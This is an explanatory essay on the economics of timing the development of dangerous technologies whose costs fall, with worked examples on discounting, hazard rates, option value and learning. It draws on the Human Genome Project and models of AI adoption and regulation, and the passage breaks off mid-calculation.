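# When to develop a dangerous technology whose development is getting cheaper

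## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Some dangerous technologies are very expensive to develop today and will probably cost much less to develop later. A programme here means an organised effort to develop such a technology, which someone must pay for before any benefit arrives. Programmes often get cheaper because of changes outside the field. When computers, laboratory instruments and DNA synthesis get cheaper, so does a programme that relies on them, even if nobody works on the technology itself. A government that wants such a technology can pay the full price now or wait until the same programme costs a fraction as much, but other governments and companies are watching the same price fall.

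Versions of this choice arose over the hydrogen bomb around 1950 and the Human Genome Project in the late 1980s. In 2003 researchers claimed that molecular manufacturing, building products atom by atom, would soon cost a fraction as much to develop. The current cases are mirror life (organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules) and frontier AI (the most capable AI systems).

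Waiting saves money and gives researchers time to learn about the danger and perhaps reduce it. It also postpones any good the technology would do, and a rival may finish first. As the price falls, more groups can build the technology, including some that could never have afforded it at the original price. It is hard to say in general whether this favours developing it early, because an early programme does not stop the price from falling, and its success may show others that the technology works.

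### Discounting: comparing costs and benefits at different dates

A programme's costs come years before its benefits, so comparing two start dates means comparing sums that fall at different times. Economists do this with a discount rate, r, which is the yearly rate at which costs and benefits count for less the later they come. The British Treasury, for example, treats £100 in hand as worth more than £100 promised for later (Parashuraman, Reuters, September 2026).

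HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public projects, put the rate at 3.5 per cent a year. Of that, 0.5 points were for impatience and 1 point was for the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe. The other 2 points were included because people are expected to be richer later, so an extra pound will do them less good. At 3.5 per cent, £100 due in ten years is worth about £71 today, and £100 due in thirty years about £36. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended 3 per cent, which the government has since adopted (University of York, 2026). The change raises the ten-year figure to about £74 and the thirty-year figure to about £41, so the choice of r matters most for distant benefits.

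If a calculation already includes the chance of disaster, or of a rival finishing first, as a separate quantity, the discount rate r must exclude those risks to avoid counting them twice. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about when to launch AI far beyond human ability, Bostrom (2026) models mortality separately and uses the discount rate only for pure impatience.

A standard rate may not suit a technology that could transform or wreck a society. Freeman and Groom advise the Treasury not to rely too heavily on a fixed schedule of rates for the largest and most transformational projects. They would also use 1.5 per cent for projects whose benefits are greatest in very bad times, such as pandemic preparedness. A programme to develop a dangerous technology could fall under either exception, so r is partly a matter of judgement.

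### Hazard rates: how a yearly chance builds up

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The chance of avoiding such a flood is 0.99 over one year, 0.99 × 0.99 over two, and about 0.74 over thirty. The chance of at least one flood during a thirty-year mortgage is therefore 26 per cent, the figure given in Iowa Homeland Security's *Understand Flood Risk*.

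With a yearly chance h, the chance that the event happens within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99% |

A 10 per cent risk each year gives a 41 per cent chance of the event over five years, not 50, because the later years matter only if the event has not already happened. Economists often do this calculation in continuous time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of limits on AI development, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent.

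The table assumes a constant rate. This is a fair approximation for a flood plain over a few decades, but it is doubtful for a rival working on the same technology, because a falling price lets more rivals try and each of them go faster.

### Irreversible choices

Many choices in a programme to develop a dangerous technology cannot be undone. Money spent cannot be recovered, other people can copy a published method, and a large enough disaster may leave nobody to try again. A developer who waits can still decide to go ahead later, so waiting has an option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

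But waiting is not fully reversible either. A government that waits ten years cannot recover the benefits it missed or undo a rival's success. Bostrom adds that a moratorium meant to be brief may become permanent. He compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but keeps balking at the cold water.

### State risk and step risk

Delay affects state risk and step risk differently. State risk accumulates the longer a situation lasts, while step risk arises once, when an advance is made. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction mainly to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its example of state risk is that an asteroid collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029.

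Bostrom illustrates state risk and step risk with a patient who has severe coronary disease. The patient runs a small risk of dying on any given day, and this state risk accumulates for as long as the disease goes untreated. An operation would carry a much larger step risk all at once, but would give the patient years of better health if it succeeded. Gan uses a mountain expedition, where each day at high altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of climbing. Climbing more slowly adds days at altitude without shortening the climb. Likewise, a slower programme adds months of state risk without changing the step risk. During a complete halt, only the state risk continues.

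Postponing a step does not by itself make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if each experiment in a series poses a fixed chance of catastrophe, changing the dates leaves the total chance unchanged. Waiting helps only if it makes the step safer, as when a patient postpones surgery until a better surgeon or technique is available. But the patient's disease continues in the meantime, and waiting can bring other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that delaying AI also leaves humanity exposed to the step risks of other technologies.

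How much state risk a delay adds depends on how safe the present is, which people disagree about sharply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world being returned to 1924 again and again. Each replay would bring back the twentieth-century nuclear standoffs, and after enough replays one would presumably end in catastrophe. They conclude that if the danger depends only on the level of technology, moving faster towards a safer level lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

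The paper limits that argument to a balanced acceleration of everything, including protective technologies, so the argument does not settle the case of a single dangerous technology. In one of the paper's examples, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while the dangerous technology alone speeds up, and the probability that civilisation survives for good drops to zero.

The answer also depends on which harms count. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the chance of human extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. Someone who counts only extinction, and leaves man-made dangers aside, would see little state risk in a decade's delay. Bostrom's paper instead considers the interests of people now alive, who have about forty years left to live on average, equivalent to a 2.5 per cent risk of death each year. By that measure, every year of waiting does significant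 harm, provided the technology would extend lives.

### The invented programme

The worked example throughout is the same invented programme, which a government can start in any year. The programme needs a large payment up front, could bring a large benefit and carries some chance of disaster. At least one rival may develop the technology first. Seven quantities, each written as a letter, describe the programme.

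| Letter | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | cost | what the government must pay before any benefit arrives |
| V | benefit | what the technology is worth to the government if it succeeds |
| r | discount rate | the yearly rate at which later costs and benefits count for less |
| g | rate of cost fall | the percentage by which C drops each year |
| h | rival hazard | the yearly chance that a rival develops the technology first |
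| K | positional loss | the harm from a rival having it first, over and above losing the prize |
| s | safety progress | the yearly rate at which safety work lowers the chance that development ends in disaster |

C, V and K are amounts, measured in money or in something the government is willing to compare with money. The others are yearly rates. If g is 20 per cent, a cost of 100 falls to 80 after one year and 64 after two. If s is 10 per cent, a 20 per cent chance of disaster falls to 18 per cent after one year and about 12 per cent after five.

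K measures how much less safe a country becomes when its enemy acquires a new weapon first. This harm is easy to confuse with the loss of V, the prize for being first, but it comes on top of that loss. K is small for a company that loses a patent race, because the company misses the prize but otherwise goes on much as before.

An accountant can estimate C, and past prices give some guide to g, but the other quantities are mostly guesswork. Gan builds his study around this uncertainty. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and regulators may have to write their rules before they know.

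### Three deciders

Bostrom stresses that nobody fully controls when advanced AI arrives. The same is true of most technologies that several groups could build. The best date to develop such a technology depends on whose interests the decision serves.

A single developer pays C from its own funds and usually collects only part of V. In a disaster it can lose everything it owns, but other people bear most of the harm. A country counts benefits and harms to its whole population, and it also faces K. For the world as a whole, much of K cancels out because one country's lost advantage is another's gain, leaving the extra harm a reckless or aggressive winner might do. The world also pays C several times over when several countries run the same programme in parallel. So the best date for the world will often be later than the best date for a country, though a developer that expects to collect very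 little of V may start later than anyone else would like.

Incentives differ even among developers of one technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) concludes that the danger from advanced AI depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as technical matters, because all of these shape how developers trade speed against safety. Citizens of one country may also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than young and comfortable people.

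The deciders also have different ways to delay development. In Bostrom's survey, a front-running developer can use some of its lead (the time its nearest rival would need to reach its present position) to take extra precautions. This pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government can impose a longer pause on everyone within its borders, but this risks driving the work abroad or into military programmes. An international agreement with good verification would prevent some of that movement. But it would also leave nowhere for development to continue, so Bostrom considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent.

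### Three points at which delay is possible

A government can delay the start of research on a dangerous technology, the completion of its development, or its deployment. Similarly, a drug company can shelve an idea before any research begins, halt a trial halfway, or hold back a medicine that is ready for sale.

Delay saves money only if it comes before the spending. Once the government has paid C, any further fall in cost helps only latecomers. But delaying research also delays learning some facts about the danger that only the research can reveal.

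Delay can improve safety more if it comes near the end of development. Bostrom separates the time until advanced AI exists from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety researchers to make moderate progress before the system exists. Once they can test the system itself, he expects weeks or months of rapid progress, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then taking time before fully deploying it. The burst of progress is an assumption of his model, and no one has observed it. Gan gives two reasons for doing some of the safety work earlier. Knowledge gained at the start can make every later stage safer, and a late pause cannot undo risks that developers have already run.

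For some technologies, the last two points nearly coincide. A self-replicating organism that could escape from a laboratory is dangerous from the day someone makes it, even if no one intends to release it. With advanced AI, the two points may be hard to tell apart for a different reason. Bostrom allows that it could arrive through a long series of partial releases, with no single launch.

Rivals also matter at each point, but to different degrees. A country that has finished a weapon but not deployed it has usually escaped most of K, because it can quickly answer a rival's deployment with its own. It still has to guard the weapon against theft and accident while holding it back. A country that has not begun the research has spent nothing but still faces all of K.

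## How much waiting saves when costs fall

If the technology in the invented programme were safe, nobody else wanted to build it, and only its price changed with time, the best time to start could be calculated from four quantities: the cost C, the benefit V, the discount rate r and the rate g at which the cost falls.

### When to stop waiting

If the government puts the programme off for a year, the bill shrinks by gC. The government also keeps its money for an extra year, which is worth rC. But the benefit arrives a year later, and that loses rV. So waiting pays as long as

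(r + g)C > rV

C here is the current cost, which keeps falling, so each further year of waiting saves less than the year before. The loss from each year of waiting stays the same. The government should start when the saving from another year of waiting equals the loss.

Calculus gives the same answer. If C₀ is today's cost and the government starts after T years, the programme's net present value (benefit minus cost, both in today's money) is

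NPV = e^(−rT) × (V − C₀e^(−gT))

The net present value of developing the technology is highest when the cost has fallen to rV / (r + g), where V is the value of the benefit, r is the discount rate and g is the rate at which the cost falls. The formula assumes that the benefit arrives as soon as the government pays.

Suppose the programme costs $10 billion today and would bring a benefit of $20 billion. The discount rate, r, is 5 per cent a year, and the cost falls at a rate, g, of 15 per cent a year. Waiting through the first year saves about $2 billion, of which $1.5 billion comes from the lower price and $0.5 billion from paying later. Delaying the benefit loses about $1 billion of its value, so the government should wait. The savings from further delay equal the losses when the cost reaches $5 billion, after about 4.6 years.

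Starting today would be worth $10 billion. Starting at the best moment is worth about $11.9 billion in today's money, because the wait takes $6.0 billion off the present value of the cost and only $4.1 billion off the present value of the benefit. (These figures treat r and g as continuous rates. Compounding once a year gives 4.8 years and $12.2 billion.)

The exact start date matters less than how fast costs fall. Starting after three years or after seven gives a result within $0.3 billion of the best, and starting at any point in the first twelve years is better than starting today.

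| Rate of cost fall (g) | Cost at which to start | Best wait | Value in today's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $10 billion | none | $10.0 billion |
| 7.5% | $8 billion | 3.0 years | $10.3 billion |
| 10% | $6.7 billion | 4.1 years | $10.9 billion |
| 15% | $5 billion | 4.6 years | $11.9 billion |
| 30% | $2.9 billion | 4.2 years | $13.9 billion |

Halving g from 15 to 7.5 per cent shortens the best wait from 4.6 years to 3.0, and the gain from waiting drops from $1.9 billion to about $0.3 billion. Doubling g to 30 per cent also shortens the wait a little, because the cost gets low enough sooner.

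The size of the benefit matters even more. By the same rule, waiting is worthwhile only while V is less than (1 + g/r) times C, or four times C in the example. If the benefit were $40 billion instead of $20 billion, the government should start at once. If it were $200 billion, the first year's delay would lose $10 billion to save $2 billion. The falling price alone is therefore a poor reason to delay a technology that its supporters expect to transform the economy.

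A lower discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait, depending on what happens to rV, the benefit lost by waiting another year. If V is a fixed sum of $20 billion, cutting r to 1 per cent lengthens the best wait to almost 14 years, because a postponed benefit loses little of its value. If V instead stands for a benefit of $1 billion a year for ever, the same cut raises V to $100 billion and shortens the best wait to about three years.

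Construction time makes the best wait longer. If the benefit came five years after the payment, it would be worth only $15.6 billion at the start date, and the best wait would grow to 6.3 years. Competition from rivals shortens the best wait, as in the economist Yoram Barzel's model of innovation timing.

### Ships that overtake and computers that improve

The same trade-off arises when waiting saves time instead of money. In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) asks when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves now can expect a later one to overtake it and settle the destination first. Kennedy calls this an incentive trap, because every generation has the same reason to stay home.

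The example, in passages that the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams quotes, begins with a ship that could make the journey in 12,000 years. Speeds double every century. A crew that waits t years therefore arrives after a total of

t + 12,000 / 2^(t/100) years

At first each year of waiting takes many years off the journey. Later the journey is so short that there is little left to save. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, worked out where the minimum lies. If the journey would take τ₀ years today and speed doubles every h years, the best wait is

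(h / ln 2) × ln(τ₀ ln 2 / h)

For Kennedy's journey this comes to a wait of about 638 years and a flight of 144. Kennedy's own figures, which appear in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), are 635 and 145. (Kennedy describes the growth as 1.4 per cent a year, but a speed that doubles every century grows by only 0.7 per cent a year.)

A crew that waits 690 years has a flight of only 100 years, but it arrives after 790 years in total, about eight years later than the crew that left at the best moment. After that moment, waiting longer no longer helps, because a crew that leaves later cannot overtake one that left earlier, as long as growth continues at the same rate.

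The best wait depends heavily on how fast top speed grows. Heller fitted a curve to top speeds from a steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe in 2015 and found that they doubled every 15 years, rather than every 100. At that rate, the best wait for Kennedy's journey would drop from 638 years to about 137. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue.

Computers provide a more down-to-earth case, with a shorter record to extrapolate. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), considered an astronomer with a fixed budget and a very long calculation. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take N months on today's machine then finishes, after s months of waiting, at

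s + N × 2^(−s/18) months

If a job would take N months on today's machine, the best wait before starting it is 26 × ln(N/26) months. For a 41.2-month job, that is a year. The job then takes 26 months on a new machine and finishes 3.25 months earlier than if it had started at once. For a job of less than 26 months, waiting only delays the result.

The 26 months is the time computers take to improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A job started at the best moment takes exactly that long, whatever its original size. Kennedy's flight of 144 years is the same quantity for ships whose speed doubles every century. Neither calculation needs a discount rate or a value for V, because both measure the loss from waiting only in time.

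*Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer modelling, applies the same reasoning and adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If it fails during the wait, the astronomer will have lost time for no gain.

### What if nobody builds?

One reader of the Centauri Dreams article had run a year-long calculation in 1982 on a $100,000 machine that a $400 home computer could later finish in under two hours. The reader wrote that waiting would have worked only because other people kept buying computers. If everyone had waited, the sales that paid for better machines would have collapsed.

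The astronomer can wait for the price of computing to fall, but much of that fall comes from the computer industry designing, making and selling machines, so the industry as a whole could not get the same fall by waiting.

Economists call this second source of improvement learning by doing. The usual formula for it is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer who described the pattern in the 1930s. The cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubles. If that percentage is 20 and the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The formula doesn't depend on the date, so if nobody builds the second unit, its cost stays at 80.

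This changes the answer for the invented programme. If costs fell only through building, and only the government could build, the cost would not fall during the wait and g would be zero. The rule would then reduce to rC > rV, which never holds for a programme worth more than it costs. Waiting would lose about $0.5 billion in the first year.

The mixed case is more realistic. Suppose costs in the field have been falling by 15 per cent a year, 5 points because computers and instruments are getting cheaper and 10 points because of work in the field itself. If a government's waiting would stop that work, it should use only the 5 per cent in the rule. In the running example, this means it should start at once.

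The government can also spend a little on better tools now and leave the main expense until later. In the table above, raising g from 7.5 to 15 per cent adds about $1.6 billion to the programme's value, so the government could reasonably pay up to that much for research that had this effect.

All of this requires knowing how much of a past fall in cost came from building the technology, and the usual way of estimating that is unreliable. Nordhaus (2014) argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* that researchers cannot easily separate learning from building from improvements that would have happened anyway, so they tend to overestimate the learning.

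Cumulative production usually grows over time, so its effect on cost is hard to separate from the effect of outside progress. Imagine a product whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year only because of outside inventions, while the total number built grows by 20 per cent a year, with both rates compounded continuously. The total doubles about every three and a half years, and the cost falls by 29 per cent with each doubling. An analyst who plots cost against production will see a strong learning curve, though there was no learning. A lower price can also cause production to rise, because it brings more buyers.

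American production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of experience from that of time, because the government ordered aircraft and ships for the war and not because they had become cheap. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) attributes roughly half of the wartime fall in costs to experience and half to a trend that continued regardless of it. If that split held for the invented programme, g would drop from 15 per cent to 7.5 per cent for a government that was the only builder. That government should wait three years at most, for a gain of about $0.3 billion. But factories that built thousands of similar aircraft had far more chance to learn by repetition than a programme that builds something once.

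The total fall in cost is hard to forecast, even without dividing it up. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied the cost records of 53 technologies. They modelled each record as a random walk with a downward drift, meaning that costs tend to fall at a steady average rate but a lucky or unlucky year shifts all later costs. They used the earlier part of each record to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast in a way their model could predict. So a planner can say roughly how wrong a ten-year forecast is likely to be, but cannot make the forecast precise.

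This is a reason for the government to reapply the rule each year with the current cost instead of fixing a start date in advance. It is also a reason to wait until the cost is somewhat below $5 billion, since a government that has not yet spent the money can still benefit if the cost falls more than expected.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, faced this choice in the late 1980s. It is a fairly clean test of the cost argument because it was not dangerous in the way a weapon is. Sequencing means working out the order of the roughly three billion bases, the chemical letters of human DNA. Mapping is the coarser task of finding where genes and other landmarks lie.

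*Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a report by the US National Research Council, found that a skilled worker could sequence 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 each. Even at the faster rate and lower price, sequencing the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. Researchers would also need to sequence DNA from other species to interpret the result, which would bring the total cost to $6 billion. The longest stretch of human DNA sequenced by then was 150,000 bases, or 0.005 per cent of the genome.

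The committee recommended starting on the maps immediately and deferring large-scale sequencing until the technology improved. Laboratories were hunting for genes one at a time and repeating much of the same work, so a shared map would quickly pay for itself. The committee also recommended trials on stretches of about a million bases and funding for tools that made the work five to ten times more efficient at each step. It asked for $200 million a year and advised against setting up one or a few large sequencing centres yet. Scrip's *Human Genome Mapping Should Take Precedence Over Gene Sequencing* reports similar advice from an industry trade association, which told a Senate subcommittee that sequencing before automation could cost $6 billion.

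This decision delayed the expensive part while funding work to lower its cost. The committee did not expect the cost to fall by itself, and it warned that without a special effort the full sequence would take many decades, if it was ever completed.

The price fell slowly at first. In 1998 laboratories were still paying about 50 cents for each finished base, and they had completed only about 6 per cent of the genome. By then the United States had spent about $1.8 billion over nine years, according to the yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*. Most of this went on work other than sequencing the human genome, including maps, new technology and the genomes of simpler organisms.

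The work then sped up. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that laboratories around the world produced a draft of the genome for about $300 million in the fifteen months to June 2000. Turning the draft into a finished sequence took until 2003 and cost about $150 million more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which keeps an archive of the project, puts the cost of a finished base at under 9 cents by November 2002.

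The fall from $1 in 1987 to 9 cents in 2002 averages about 15 per cent a year, close to the rate in the running example. With r at 5 per cent, deferring a $3 billion sequencing effort would have been better under the rule only if the sequence was worth less than about $12 billion. Nobody had a reliable estimate of its value. The advice to defer looks sound on cost, but an enthusiast who valued the sequence at $50 billion could have used the same arithmetic to argue for starting at once. The practical objection to starting at once would have been the difficulty of finding staff for 30,000 person-years of work.

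The average also combines two very different rates. The price fell by about 6 per cent a year up to 1998 and by about a third a year over the next four years, just when laboratories began sequencing on a large scale. Learning by doing could explain the faster fall, but so could better machines, which arrived at the same time.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a competing company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome privately. According to Smaglik's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, Celera planned to have a version ready four years before the public project's deadline. Scientists on the public project insisted that this was not a race. In September they presented a plan to finish by the end of 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

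Celera probably was not responsible for those two years. NHGRI (1998) described the new plan as the product of a year and a half of consultation with hundreds of scientists, so the planning began more than a year before Celera's announcement. Celera seems more likely to have influenced the promise of a working draft by the end of 2001, the year the company was aiming for. The public project completed its draft eighteen months before that date.

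Celera began about eight years after the public project and came close to overtaking it, much like one of Kennedy's later ships. But a later ship gets no help from the one it passes, whereas Celera could use the maps and sequence data that the public project had released. Its low cost therefore does not show what sequencing the genome would have cost if everyone had waited until 1998.

Some of the fall in cost clearly came from outside the project. In the 1980s, before the project began, a biotechnology company developed the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying a chosen piece of DNA millions of times. Members of the committee wrote soon afterwards, in *A Common Language for Physical Mapping of the Human Genome*, that it offered a way round two of the main problems in making a physical map. Cheaper computers also helped, and biologists would have had them without the project.

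Oak Ridge lists cheaper sequencing among the Human Genome Project's primary goals, and the project funded both research on new methods and the large laboratories that used them. NHGRI estimates that in 2003 a second genome of the same kind would have cost about $50 million, compared with $450 million for the draft and finishing work on the first. The second would have been cheaper partly because machines had improved and partly because the first team had already made the maps and learned how to do the job.

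The price fell much faster after the project ended. NHGRI put the cost of a draft genome at about $14 million in 2006, just above $4,000 in mid-2015 and below $1,500 by the end of that year. If the cost had fallen from 2006 at the earlier rate of 15 per cent a year, it would have been about $3 million in 2015. The new machines came largely from private companies, but public funding continued. Powledge reported in *Genomes Galore* that NHGRI was spending $32 million on technology aimed at a $1,000 genome.

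The cheap genomes are also a different product from the one the project produced. NHGRI says its cost figures since January 2008 are for re-sequencing, in which a computer lines up short fragments of a person's DNA against an existing human genome. Without that reference, each genome would need more sequencing. A government that skipped the project in 1988 to wait for the 2015 price would still have needed someone to produce the first reference genome.

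## What is learned during the wait and whether the danger falls

So far we have assumed that the invented programme is safe and that the government knows what it will get for its money. A government considering a dangerous technology usually doesn't know how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. Waiting may give the government time to find out how dangerous the technology is, and give safety researchers time to make it less dangerous. The safety research helps even if the government launches without learning anything, but learning about the danger helps only if the government acts on what it learns.

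### The value of deciding later

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea of option value, the value of keeping a choice open. They showed that someone who expects to learn more should be slower than the average costs and benefits suggest to make an irreversible choice, such as building on wild land. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. A firm that invests gives up that right, so it should count that loss as a cost of investing.

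Suppose a government has finished developing a technology and must decide whether to launch it. The technology has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, in which case a launch brings $30 billion, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case a launch does $60 billion of irreversible harm. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 60, or $12 billion on average.

If waiting a year would show whether the technology is safe, the government could launch only if it was. It would have an 80 per cent chance of getting $30 billion and would otherwise get nothing, which is worth $24 billion a year from now, or about $22.9 billion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. If the government learns nothing during the year, it will face the same gamble as it does now, but a year later, which is worth only $11.4 billion today.

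The news is therefore worth about $11.4 billion, the difference in value between waiting with it and waiting without it. None of this comes from a falling price, and the government would gain from waiting for the news even if costs never changed. A falling price can also justify waiting when there is nothing to learn.

At these odds, it is worth waiting up to 14 years for a decisive answer. With a weaker test that detects half of all dangerous technologies and never flags a safe one, the informed wait is still worth $17.1 billion. Even a test that detects only one dangerous technology in twenty would just about justify a year's delay.

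But news has value only if it could change the decision. With these payoffs, launching is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below one in three. If a warning raised the chance from 20 to 30 per cent, the government should still launch, so it would have gained nothing by waiting for the warning. A government that has already decided to launch whatever the tests find also gains nothing by waiting for the results.

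### News that comes with time and news that takes work

Whether a developer learns anything by waiting a year depends on the kind of uncertainty it faces. *Investments of uncertain cost* (Pindyck, 1993) distinguishes two kinds. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm acts. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the project will take, and it shrinks only as the work proceeds. Pindyck applied the distinction to the decision to start or continue building a nuclear power plant in the 1980s.

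Uncertainty about prices is a reason to wait, because a firm can watch prices without spending anything. Technical uncertainty can be a reason to start, because waiting may not reveal what a project will cost, even over decades. Suppose a project would bring $20 billion and would cost either $10 billion or $40 billion, with equal chances. The average cost is $25 billion, so a government that committed to the whole project at the outset would lose $5 billion on average. If a $1 billion pilot would reveal the true cost, a government that runs the pilot and continues only if the cost is $10 billion can expect to gain $4 billion (ignoring discounting).

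Knowledge about danger also comes from both kinds of source. A government may learn from progress in neighbouring sciences, or from another country's accident, without doing any work of its own. Other facts will emerge only from work on the technology itself. In the launch example, a government that shelves the technology and tests nothing gets $11.4 billion, less than it would get by launching at once. It could instead spend up to $10.9 billion on a decisive year of testing and still do better than if it launched at once.

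Testing may itself be dangerous, however, as with a self-replicating organism that could escape from the laboratory. Useful research is then limited to what scientists can do without making the organism, such as studying its separate parts or working on defences against it.

### Adopting a technology while watching for harm

A government can launch a technology in only some industries. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

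In this model, society learns as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The paper's numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has dropped to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent.

The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, beginning where it could do least harm, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. In one example, half of the industries that adopt the technology cannot switch back, and a disaster would do damage equal to one to five times an industry's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

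Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do would exceed what it produces, and sooner if the damage would be smaller. They give two reasons for the slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also means faster growth in the possible damage. And when benefits grow almost as fast as discounting shrinks them, a few years' delay loses very little of their value.

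In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong industries first. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. One remedy in the paper is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a disaster has become unlikely enough.

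All this assumes that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people can discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If people can also stop using it, this favours starting sooner.

The launch example shows why. Suppose now that the $30 billion and the $60 billion are yearly amounts, over two years, and that the government can withdraw the technology after the first. A launch is worth $12 billion in the first year and also reveals whether the technology is safe. In the second year the government continues only if it is, which adds $22.9 billion. The total is $34.9 billion, against $11.4 billion for a government that holds back for a year and learns nothing. An early launch would be worth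 trying even if the chance of harm were as high as 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when there is nothing to learn. (The 2024 draft of the paper has a sign wrong in its general formula, which would put the limit at 95 per cent. The 49 per cent follows from the payoffs.)

The advice changes when use is irreversible. The table shows how learning affects early adoption, compared with a case where nobody can learn.

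| Where the knowledge comes from | People can stop using the technology | People cannot stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use in the real world | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if it looks beneficial; perhaps try it on a small scale if it looks harmful |
| Laboratories, or time alone | No change | Adopt more slowly if it looks beneficial; no change if it looks harmful |

Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as medicines, which behave in much the same way outside the laboratory. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a test of an AI tutor might reveal that students lose motivation, but not the new ways of learning that develop over several years.

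Gans mainly has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and weaker computer security, which a government could notice and respond to. The argument for learning through use is much weaker for a weapon, or for an organism that spreads by itself, because the first clear sign of harm might be the disaster itself.

In both models, everyone learns the same things at the same time. In practice, a developer usually knows more than its regulator and has reasons not to share bad news. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a regulator that cannot tell what a developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn. The developer wants to go further than the regulator would like, perhaps because other people would suffer part of the harm. The paper looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn.

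Under that rule, a developer pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing more, but it can develop the technology only up to a hard limit. If it finds bad news before reaching the limit, it has good reason to stop, and the regulator would want it to. At the limit it has to stop, however confident it has become.

The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If the harm would come as one large disaster, each stretch of work without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, and it may become just confident enough to carry on when a regulator with the same information would stop. Under some other rules, such as a tax that rises steadily with the amount of development, the outcome for the regulator can be arbitrarily bad.

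So years without harm reassure society in one model but mislead a developer in another. How reassuring they should be depends on whether a real danger would have caused harm by now. If an AI system becomes dangerous only above a certain level of ability, ten safe years below that level provide little evidence about what happens above it.

The regulator can raise the limit as it becomes more confident, but Koh and Sanguanmoo would have it adjust the limit only in response to its own beliefs. This makes in-house expertise valuable, because a regulator that cannot learn for itself has no good grounds for moving the limit. To guarantee against the worst case, the regulator must accept that such a rule will sometimes delay a technology that was safe all along.

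### Danger in the running example

The programme in the running example costs $10 billion today and would bring $20 billion. If the technology is safe, the best time to start the programme is after 4.6 years.

Now suppose that development has a 5 per cent chance, p, of causing a disaster with a loss, D, of $100 billion. The expected loss is pD, or $5 billion. Safety research lowers the chance by 20 per cent a year, so s is 20 per cent. Waiting now pays as long as

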